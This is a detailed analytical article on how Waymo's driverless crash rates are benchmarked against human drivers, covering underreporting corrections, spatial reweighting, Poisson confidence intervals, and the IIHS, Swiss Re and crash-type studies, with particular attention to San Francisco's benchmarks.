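NHTSA's researchers estimate that 32 percent of crashes with a nonfatal injury are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, the estimated share that is reported, which raises the rate by about 47 percent. In San Francisco, it goes from 3.98 to 5.82.

The argument for correcting the police data is that it lacks a third of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. But the correction relies on a national estimate assembled from police data, insurance records and a telephone survey, and much of the underlying data is more than a decade old. Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits also vary from place to place.

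Some local evidence suggests that the correction is not too large for San Francisco. City health officials compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28 percent of pedestrians and 33 percent of cyclists. Severe injuries are normally reported to the police more often than minor ones. These studies include no similar check for Phoenix or Atlanta. Scanlon and colleagues recommend calculating the injury comparison both with and without the correction and treating the two results as bounds.

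Waymo does not correct the human rates of serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes for underreporting. Police miss fewer of these crashes than of less severe ones, but they still miss some, so the uncorrected benchmark makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

#### The spatial adjustment

Robotaxis go where people order rides, which tends to mean dense neighborhoods with more crashes. A county's average human crash rate instead reflects where residents drive. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, proposes reweighting the human rate to match where the robotaxis drive.

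In a hypothetical county, human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. Robotaxis in the county do 60 percent of their driving downtown. Human drivers with the same split would average 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 crashes per million miles, which is the fair benchmark for the robotaxis' crash rate.

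Waymo does the same calculation using a grid of small map cells instead of two districts. The benchmark is the sum of *w* × *r* over all the cells, where *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven in a cell and *r* is the human crash rate there. The adjusted injury benchmarks on the hub are higher than the older county figures by about 8 percent in Phoenix, 10 percent in Los Angeles and 15 percent in San Francisco. Most of that increase presumably comes from the spatial adjustment.

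The method cannot yet account for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages that are not broken down by hour. This matters because Chen and colleagues found that human crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than residents do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. A smaller share would lead the comparison to overstate it.

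### How much could be luck

A fleet with a constant crash risk will still have more crashes in some months than in others. Waymo's researchers treat the number of crashes as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events. Under this model, a fleet that averages 10 crashes over a given distance will quite often have 7 or 13.

An exact Poisson interval uses the observed count to give a range for the true average. Waymo's vehicles had 4 injury crashes in their first 7.14 million driverless miles. The 95 percent interval for the average over that distance runs from 1.09, where the chance of seeing 4 or more crashes would be 2.5 percent, to 10.24, where the chance of seeing 4 or fewer would be 2.5 percent. Dividing both ends by 7.14 gives a rate between 0.15 and 1.43 per million miles. For *n* crashes in *m* million miles, the interval for the rate runs from G(0.025,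 *n*)/*m* to G(0.975, *n* + 1)/*m*, where G is the quantile function of the gamma distribution, a standard function in statistical software.

This method is called "exact" to distinguish it from the familiar shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard deviations. With 4 crashes, the shortcut gives a range from almost 0 to 8, which is too low at both ends. With hundreds of crashes, the two methods give nearly the same range.

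Chance affects the human benchmark much less than Waymo's crash rate, because the benchmark is based on billions of miles. Kusano and colleagues compared the two rates using a related method that allows for chance in both, but the width of the resulting range still depends almost entirely on how many crashes Waymo's vehicles had.

A company needs more miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers when the outcome is rarer. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet would need to have an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the national benchmark. A fleet with half the human rate of police-reported crashes would need about 6.4 million miles. For serious injuries it would need 240 million miles, or 56 million if its rate were a tenth of the human one, and for deaths it would need far more.

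### The results as the miles grew

Kusano and colleagues made the first full comparison, over 7.14 million miles driven through October 2023, three-quarters of them in Phoenix. They found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80 percent below the human benchmark of 2.80, and 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55 percent below the benchmark of 4.68. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction in injury crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 96 percent. In Phoenix alone, the difference in injury crashes was too small to rule out chance.

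People still quote the figures Waymo (2023) announced with the study's preprint, an 85 percent reduction in injury crashes and a 57 percent reduction in police-reported ones. Kusano and colleagues' summary on the company's website also still gives the old injury rate of 0.41 per million miles. That rate corresponds to 3 crashes over 7.14 million miles, while the journal version has 4. A single crash therefore seems to account for the whole difference between 85 and 80 percent.

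By January 2025 the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, enough to test the airbag and serious-injury outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by largely the same Waymo team, reports significantly lower rates for both, as well as for injuries. Of the eleven crash types it examines, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). No type had a significantly higher rate than the benchmark.

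The latest figures run through June 2026 and combine every software version Waymo has used without a driver. Nearly four-fifths of the miles were driven after January 2025, so the figures reflect the recent fleet much more than the early one.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
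| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row amounts to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. If the benchmark is right, an exact Poisson interval around 182 puts the reduction between roughly 79 and 85 percent.

The last row depends on very few events. Waymo's vehicles had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. That is a reduction of about 95 percent, and at least 85 percent even allowing for chance. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports that it has to request, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to about 90 percent.

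The injury reduction has hardly changed since 2023, going from 80 to 82 percent, but both rates used to calculate it have risen. Waymo's rate went from 0.56 to 0.67, and the benchmark from 2.80 to 3.77. Waymo's older rate is based on only 4 crashes, so its rise could easily be chance. The benchmark rose because the fleet now does more of its driving in San Francisco, where human drivers have more injury crashes, and because Waymo added the spatial adjustment.

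The injury reduction also varies by city: 90 percent in San Francisco, 87 in Atlanta, 84 in Austin, 71 in Phoenix and 65 in Los Angeles. Most of this variation comes from the benchmarks, which range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

### Where the advantage is smaller

The hub also gives injury crashes by type. These are the main ones:

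| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48 percent of Waymo's. The study covering 56.7 million miles did not list them among the crash types with significant reductions.

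The rear-end category combines hitting the car ahead with being hit from behind, and the hub's chart does not separate them. In every two-car rear-end collision, one vehicle hits the other, so about half the human-driven cars in these crashes are the ones hit. A fleet that never hit the car ahead, but was hit from behind as often as human-driven cars are, would show a reduction of about 50 percent. Waymo's 48 percent reduction fits a system that almost never rear-ends other cars but does little to avoid being rear-ended.

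An airbag went off in at least one vehicle in roughly 79 Waymo crashes, but one went off in the Waymo vehicle in only about 13 of them. The equivalent proportion in the human benchmark is much higher, at about two-thirds. Front airbags generally deploy in the vehicle that hits something with its front, so these figures also suggest that another driver ran into the Waymo car in most of these crashes.

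Such crashes matter even when someone else was at fault. A car that brakes harder or more often than the drivers behind it expect may get hit more, and the people in both vehicles can be hurt. A reader cannot tell from the published counts alone whether Waymo's vehicles are struck more often than human-driven cars, less often or equally often.

Secondary crashes are those in which a vehicle becomes involved after an earlier collision, as when a car bounces off one vehicle into a second. Waymo had 59 percent fewer secondary crashes with injuries than expected for human drivers. It had 19 with airbag deployments against an expected 30, which the hub does not treat as a significant difference. Head-on crashes with airbag deployments also showed no significant difference, at 9 against an expected 13, although those numbers are too small to show much either way. Waymo may not do clearly better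 in these crashes because a driving system has limited ways to escape a car that has already lost control.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives some support for this pattern. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with the mix among human drivers. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes form a smaller share of the driverless crashes, as one would expect if their rates had fallen by more than the overall crash rate. Because the comparison uses no mileage, it doesn't depend on Waymo's mileage being correct, but it also cannot show that the overall rate fell.

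### How far the 82 percent depends on the benchmark

The simplest test of the injury result is to remove the underreporting correction. The benchmark then falls from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's rate stays at 0.67, so the reduction becomes 1 − 0.67/2.56, or about 74 percent.

The 74 percent figure assumes that every injury crash is reported to the police, which nobody believes. The reasonable range on this point therefore runs from 74 percent to somewhat above 82, because more than 32 percent of injury crashes may go unreported. The low end is outside the 79 to 85 percent range that chance allows. Chance was the biggest source of doubt about Waymo's injury rate at 7 million miles, but at 271 million the way the benchmark is constructed matters more, and further driving will not resolve that doubt.

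San Francisco also has a large influence on the comparison. The city accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because its benchmark crash rate is so high. The hub provides figures by city, so readers can recalculate the comparison without San Francisco.

| Version of the comparison | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
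| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| No underreporting correction | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Without San Francisco | 2.49 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Without San Francisco or the correction | 1.69 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with the plain county rates of 2022 | 2.26 | 0.68 | 70% |

The bottom row leaves out both the underreporting correction and the spatial adjustment. The comparison is rough because the county rate covers only San Francisco County, and some of Waymo's Bay Area miles were driven outside it.

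A large difference remains in all of these versions. Waymo's injury rate would equal the human one only if the true benchmark were less than a fifth of the published figure. "Well over half" is a safer description of the reduction than "82 percent". The airbag result is a better source for a precise number because it needs no correction for unreported crashes. It also shows an 82 percent reduction, which is some reassurance that the injury result is not caused by the correction.

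### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, traffic safety researchers from universities, insurers and driverless-vehicle companies met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the fifteen resulting recommendations for retrospective automated vehicle evaluation (RAVE). The recommendations cover the quality of the analysis, transparency and interpretation.

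The first recommendation is to make the crash and mileage data for human drivers and automated vehicles compatible, and most of Waymo's method is an attempt to do this. The second is to be as accurate as possible and, where a bias remains, to test how much it matters or choose the option that understates the automated system's safety. Other recommendations are to quantify uncertainty, describe the service being studied, and document each step so that someone with the same data could repeat the work.

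Two of the recommendations on interpretation correct common mistakes. The first is not to extend results from minor crashes to severe ones, because the causes may differ. A fleet with half as many minor crashes may not have half as many deaths. The second is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 percent fewer, a difference that is clear only from the rates. California's old figure of miles per disengagement had the same defect.

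Waymo's team published an assessment of its 2025 study against the checklist and considers the hub compliant. The hub could follow the second recommendation more closely, because its charts use only the benchmark corrected for underreporting. Kusano and colleagues reported the injury comparison both with the correction (80 percent) and without it (71 percent).

The checklist is a useful standard, and work has begun on turning it into an international one. Seven of its fifteen authors worked for driverless-vehicle developers, four of them at Waymo, including the lead author, so it is not wholly independent of the companies it would apply to. Two others, Teoh and Kidd, belong to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and also wrote its separate crash study. The recommendations are ordinary good practice, and several would make it harder for a company to exaggerate its safety. But following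 the checklist doesn't establish that 32 percent is the right correction for Phoenix. Similarly, Lin and colleagues rank studies that divide crashes by miles above raw incident counts as evidence, but add that the validity of these studies depends on how the researchers build the benchmark.

### When the company is the author

Waymo employees wrote the benchmark paper, both crash comparisons, and the paper on the spatial adjustment. The company responds to the objection that it is assessing its own safety by pointing to peer review and open data.

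Both crash comparisons and the benchmark paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Peer reviewers can judge whether the methods are clear, the statistics suit the data and the evidence supports the conclusions. They do not normally inspect a company's vehicle logs or look for crashes that it failed to report. They also did not review the figures for 271.3 million miles. When Waymo updates the hub, it applies the published methods to new data, sometimes with revisions that it explains in release notes.

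Anyone can download Waymo's miles in each city and map cell, the human crashes and miles used for the benchmark, and a list of the federal report numbers that Waymo counted under each outcome. A skeptic can look up a crash, change its classification and recalculate the rate. These files are enough to detect an arithmetic error or a benchmark that depends heavily on one city.

They are less useful for checking the raw records, because Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. Large-scale falsification seems unlikely, though. Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to the human benchmark, and California regulators receive separate mileage reports. Injuries would also be hard to hide from NHTSA, because the people hurt, their insurers and the police would probably know about them.

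Selective choices are harder to rule out. Researchers who work for Waymo decide which outcomes to put first, which correction to apply and when to change a method. Each decision can be defensible even if together they favor the company. Some of their choices work against Waymo, such as leaving airbag and serious-injury crashes uncorrected. Outsiders can rerun the comparison with different choices and test it against records that Waymo did not write.

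## Outside checks on Waymo's record

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that auto insurers fund, released its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68 percent. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 60 and 75 percent.

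Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the same federal crash reports and published mileage as Waymo does, but adjusted for unreported crashes differently. Waymo raises the human crash rate to include injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. The IIHS researchers instead left the police figures unchanged and removed from Waymo's record the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported.

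### Which crashes IIHS counted

After removing duplicate records from the federal files, the researchers had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped 239 because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate arm came down on a car. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes. They kept crashes in which a safety driver took over at the last moment to try to avoid a collision.

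The three authors read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. An airbag deployment was enough to make a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They rated 80 crashes reportable, 79 maybe reportable and 577 not reportable. They counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which works against the companies, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22 percent. Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of them, and in 64 of those nobody was in the Waymo's driver's seat. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give the rate of 1.28 per million miles.

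The 64 crashes come from a pool of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, and sorting that pool differently gives very different rates.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable and maybe (the IIHS result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The same, plus 16% of the rejected crashes | 113 | 2.27 | 44% lower |
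| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The third row comes from a check in the preprint. Teoh and colleagues found that federal reports mentioned police involvement for 68 percent of the crashes they had rated reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of those they had rejected. If the same 16 percent applies to Waymo's 308 rejected crashes, and all of those should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if about 139 of the 308 had been wrongly rejected.

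The written accounts are a bigger weakness than the authors' judgment, because companies write them and nearly all the published versions are partly redacted. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of reports. In 46 percent of crashes where the report named a police agency, the model rated the crash not reportable and the written account did not mention the police. Someone who reads only the accounts will miss some crashes that the police knew about. On a set of crashes chosen to match the IIHS sample, Jang's model rated 27 percent reportable, and the institute rated 22 percent. Raising Waymo's count in that proportion would reduce the 68 percent to about 61.

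IIHS found an injury crash rate of 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 81 percent lower, almost the same as the 82 percent reduction reported on its hub. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods handle unreported crashes differently. But the IIHS sorting slightly favored Waymo. Across all companies, it removed 34 of the 75 crashes with a minor, moderate or serious injury, or 45 percent, while Waymo assumes that human drivers leave 32 percent of injury crashes unreported. If the sorting had removed only 32 percent, Waymo's rate would be about 77 percent lower than the human rate.

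### Rear-end crashes and cyclists

The IIHS preprint separates hitting the car ahead from being hit from behind, which Waymo's hub does not. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the car ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The interval around the second figure runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, so chance can't quite be ruled out. The result is still good evidence against the worry that Waymo's cars get hit much more than other cars because they brake unexpectedly.

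The figures for cyclists show very little about whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, where the human rate would have produced two or three. That is 19 percent more per mile, with an interval from 62 percent fewer to 3.7 times as many. Companies had to report any contact with a cyclist, however slight, so Waymo's count is more likely than the police count to include trivial crashes. The hub's 86 percent reduction in cyclist injury crashes is much better evidence, because it comes from more than five times the mileage.

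### Results by city

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 percent below the human rate, and with one more, 55 percent above it. IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports Waymo's Austin rate as 4 percent higher than the human rate, which matches the unrounded rates.

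San Francisco is more puzzling. Its 25 crashes are enough to matter, and an exact Poisson interval around that count puts the reduction between 4 and 58 percent. The human benchmark is the likely reason the reduction is small. In the San Francisco area, 53 percent of the human drivers in police-reported crashes were in crashes with an injury or death, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Police in San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes, rather than drivers there having unusually few, and this makes the human rate look low. Injury crashes should be less affected, and the reductions for those are similar, at 81 percent in Phoenix, 77 percent in Los Angeles and 76 percent in San Francisco.

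The pooled human rate of 4.06 is also slightly flawed because it weights each city by human drivers' mileage. Humans drove far more in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, while Waymo drove more in San Francisco. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles lowers the human rate to 3.84 and the reduction from 68 to 67 percent.

### How far the IIHS study is independent

Teoh and colleagues chose the human-driver data, the areas and the rule for counting crashes, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the accounts of its own crashes. Their study is therefore an outside analysis of company data, not an outside measurement. Two of the three authors also wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's staff, and Waymo's hub includes praise for the company's openness from the institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". None of this suggests that Waymo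 influenced the result.

The preprint lists other limits. The sorting was subjective, and the mileage figures for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco changed abruptly in 2024, perhaps because of an error in the source data. The comparison did not match the time of day or the type of vehicle, and the human crash counts cover larger areas than Waymo served. According to the preprint, the result may not apply to other companies or to the places Waymo enters next, and a rate below the human average does not by itself make a service safe. The preprint has been submitted to a journal but has not yet passed peer review.

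In the announcement, David Harkey, the institute's president, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the current data system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Reading hundreds of accounts by hand took so much work that the researchers consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage by month and place so that anyone can calculate a crash rate from the latest files.

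### Insurance claims

Researchers can use insurance claims to compare drivers without police records. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has produced two studies with Waymo. Both count third-party liability claims, in which someone demands payment for damage or an injury they blame on the insured driver.

| Waymo miles in the study | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
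| 3.8 million | 76% fewer | None |
| 25.3 million | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |

Waymo reports these results on its hub. The larger study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars and found reductions almost as large.

Waymo writes that its system "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims over the first 3.8 million miles. That wording is too strong for such a short distance, because having no claims is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of almost one claim per million miles. The second study's figure of a 92 percent reduction is more informative, and it implies that there had been at least one such claim by then.

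Liability claims reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do. The hub counts crashes that other drivers caused, but their victims would normally claim against the other driver. This may be why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. A fleet that rarely hits others but still gets hit should look better on claims than on crashes. The IIHS figures for rear-end collisions show that pattern.

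But a claim also depends on what people do after the crash. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company can often show that the other driver was at fault, which may discourage weak claims. A large company might also attract claims that nobody would bother to make against a private driver. Some claims arrive long after the crash, and a company can pay for a scratched door without involving an insurer. Some of these effects can raise the number of recorded claims and others can lower it, and the headline percentages do not show how large they are.

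The studies are only partly independent of Waymo. Waymo describes the first as led by Swiss Re, and it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Heliyon*, but three of its six authors also wrote Waymo's crash comparison at 7.14 million miles. So did four of the second study's six authors. Waymo published that study, which the hub lists as still under peer review. The best reason to give the studies some weight is that the claims come from people trying to get paid, and Waymo does not decide whether they file.

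### Comparing the kinds of crashes

Jang's study doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies other than Waymo. It compares the share of crashes that each type makes up for human drivers and driverless fleets, but these shares don't show how often a fleet crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, including 20 that involve a single vehicle, and a driverless fleet has 50 crashes, including 5 that do. Single-vehicle crashes make up 20 percent of the human total and 10 percent of the fleet's. A fleet with 500 crashes over the same distance, including 50 single-vehicle crashes, would have the same 10 percent share.

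Jang collected records of 2,450 crashes from the federal files for 2021 to 2026. The comparison with human drivers uses the 828 that happened by the end of 2024, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ends there. Of these 828, 576 involved vehicles with no driver on board. Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify each crash by type from the accounts. Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and of driverless operation, and accepted only differences that appeared every time.

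Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because Jang could check the model's coding of those crashes against separate fields in the federal form, and correcting the errors made the difference larger. No field identifies turns across another vehicle's path, and a cruder check based on turning movements did not confirm that finding in every version.

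In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Among human drivers the two are equally common. The difference could mean that driverless vehicles seldom hit others, or that they get hit unusually often. The IIHS study includes mileage, which makes it possible to distinguish these explanations, and its results support the first one for Waymo. Without Waymo's crashes, Jang's ratio is about one to seven, still well below the human ratio, but so few crashes remain that the figure is very imprecise.

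The study also found that a tow is an unreliable sign of a serious crash when the vehicle is automated. The full set of crashes included 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because automated vehicles are usually the ones that get hit, often while stationary. Operators tow a car when it can no longer drive itself, even if a person could drive it home. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash makes backing crashes appear ten times as prominent among driverless vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

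The language model assigned the right type in 74 percent of the crashes that Jang could check. Of the 26 crashes in which the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, the model identified only 7, apparently because operators described their own vehicles favorably. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the form's fixed fields rather than the model's classifications.

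An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), matched 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones. Accidents with automated driving were less likely in most of the matched situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. The turning result appears to contradict Jang's, but the two are hard to compare because Abdel-Aty and Ding's data include driver assistance systems and Jang separated turns across oncoming traffic from other turns.

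The dawn and dusk result is still unsettled. The figure of 5.25 is not a risk per mile, because the data cover accidents but not the miles driven at each hour. IIHS found that 41 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, but it could not calculate a rate because it also had no mileage by lighting. Robotaxis may simply do more of their driving in the evening.

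### The claim that Waymo crashed four times as often

Mary Cummings, a safety engineer at George Mason University, made this claim in 2024. Waymo's researchers pointed out that she had compared every crash Waymo reported in San Francisco with a national crash rate for human drivers that covers only police-reported crashes.

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues judged 19 percent of the San Francisco crashes in their sample to be reportable. If the same share applied to Cummings's figure of 16.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes would be about 3.1, a quarter below the national human rate of 4.1. This estimate is rough because the 19 percent covers several companies and a longer period. But the difference in reporting is large enough to account for the whole fourfold gap, so her figure is not good evidence that Waymo was more dangerous than human drivers.

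Another way to correct the mismatch is to find human drivers whose minor crashes also get reported. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber's filings with California's utilities commission. In San Francisco, Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, automated cars with a safety driver had 15.7, and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1. Waymo's figure comes from only 14 crashes in about a million miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 8 to 24. Uber drivers may also have left some minor crashes unreported. The comparison gives no reason to think that Waymo had more minor crashes than professional drivers in the same city, but there is too little data to show that Waymo had fewer.

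Cummings' broader objection does not depend on the fourfold figure. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*, she argues that self-driving cars might merely replace human driving errors with "human coding errors". The law professor Matthew Wansley expects them to make mistakes that people would not. Both could be right even if the total number of crashes falls. So far neither IIHS nor Jang has found a type of crash that is clearly more common among driverless cars, but their categories are too broad to reveal a strange failure that happened only a few times.

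### San Francisco's two benchmarks

IIHS calculates that human drivers in San Francisco are in 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's hub puts the same rate at 6.71, more than five times as high. Both figures count vehicles in crashes, exclude freeways and start from California's police records, so a gap this large needs explaining.

The county rate that Waymo's researchers published for 2022 helps divide the gap into steps. The last column of the table compares Waymo's current rate on the hub, 0.67, with each benchmark.

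| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Per million miles | Increase over the line above | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, wider urban area, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | | 47% |
| IIHS, wider urban area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 1.09 times | 52% |
| San Francisco County, 2022, uncorrected | 3.98 | 2.86 times | 83% |
| The same with the underreporting correction | 5.82 | 1.46 times | 88% |
| Waymo's hub | 6.71 | 1.15 times | 90% |

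The underreporting correction explains a factor of just under 1.5. Without it, the hub's benchmark would be about 4.56, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The difference in years matters less. The IIHS rate for 2024 is unusually low because the recorded mileage of human drivers jumped by 28 percent that year while the number of crashes barely changed. That looks more like a change in the records than in the traffic. The final step combines the spatial adjustment with any later updates to Waymo's data.

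The largest step by far is from the wider urban area to the county. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places nearby, while Waymo drove mostly in the city of San Francisco during those years. Differences in definition are unlikely to matter much, because they would appear in other cities too. For Phoenix in 2022, IIHS has 1.21 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's researchers have 1.24, even though only IIHS includes trucks and buses. The results differ this widely only in San Francisco, where the city is very different from the region around it.

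The area may still not explain the whole step. If, for example, a sixth of the region's surface-street driving was in the county, the rest of the region would need a rate of about 0.87 to bring the average down to 1.39. That is well below Phoenix's rate and seems low for an area that includes Oakland. The IIHS count may be missing some human crashes, since California's records often lack coordinates and the researchers had to match many crashes by city name. The mileage estimates for the county or the region could also be wrong. Someone with the crash and mileage files could test this by calculating the county's rate with the IIHS method.

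The county is the better area for judging cars that drove in the city. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area on the grounds that people drive throughout it and researchers can define it the same way everywhere. That makes it convenient for a national study, but using it means comparing Waymo's driving in dense city traffic partly with suburban driving, so the IIHS result for San Francisco probably understates Waymo's advantage. The benchmark in Waymo's hub is better matched to the place but depends on a national correction that may not fit the city. It also changes between editions of the hub. An earlier edition gave San Francisco 7.91 injury crashes per million miles, 18 percent more than the current figure, perhaps because the service has since spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area.

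The first row of the table is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. It counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only police-reported injuries for human drivers, and it includes the calmer suburbs in the human rate. Waymo's rate is still 47 percent lower, though allowing for chance, the reduction could be as small as about 31 percent. IIHS's own comparison uses its stricter count for Waymo as well, 0.31 per million miles, and shows a 76 percent reduction, but this is based on only five crashes. A city official who wanted one figure for San Francisco could reasonably use the 83 percent reduction from the uncorrected county rate, which compares Waymo with local drivers and requires no assumptions about unreported crashes.

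## Which human drivers and which crashes belong in the comparison

Waymo and the IIHS researchers both compare robotaxis with all drivers in the area, careful or not. A fleet could beat the average for that group and still drive worse than a careful person. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), an article about the IIHS study, makes this objection in its headline. A benchmark based on a different group of drivers would answer a different question.

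| Human drivers | What the comparison shows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone driving in the area | Whether robotaxis crash less than current traffic | Police records miss many crashes |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person | Nobody records how far people drive in that state |
| Drivers of recent cars | Whether a robotaxi beats a person with modern safety equipment | Insurers hold the claims data |
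| Ride-hail drivers | Whether a robotaxi is safer than the Uber it replaces | Companies report crashes inconsistently and withhold mileage |

### Sober and attentive drivers

Police often note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but official mileage estimates cover all traffic, so nobody can calculate a separate crash rate for sober drivers. Waymo gives this as its reason for comparing its vehicles with all local drivers. Attention is even harder to measure, because the same driver may look at a phone during one mile and not the next.

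A fair benchmark has to leave out drunk drivers but still count the sober drivers they hit, because drunk drivers hit robotaxis too. Leaving out every crash that involved a drunk driver would also leave out those sober drivers.

Even without knowing how many miles impaired and distracted drivers travel, we can limit how much excluding them could change the comparison. If they account for 40 percent of the vehicles in injury crashes and 10 percent of the miles, everyone else accounts for 60 percent of the vehicles and 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. Waymo's benchmark would then fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.5, and its own rate of 0.67 would be 73 percent below the benchmark instead of 82 percent.

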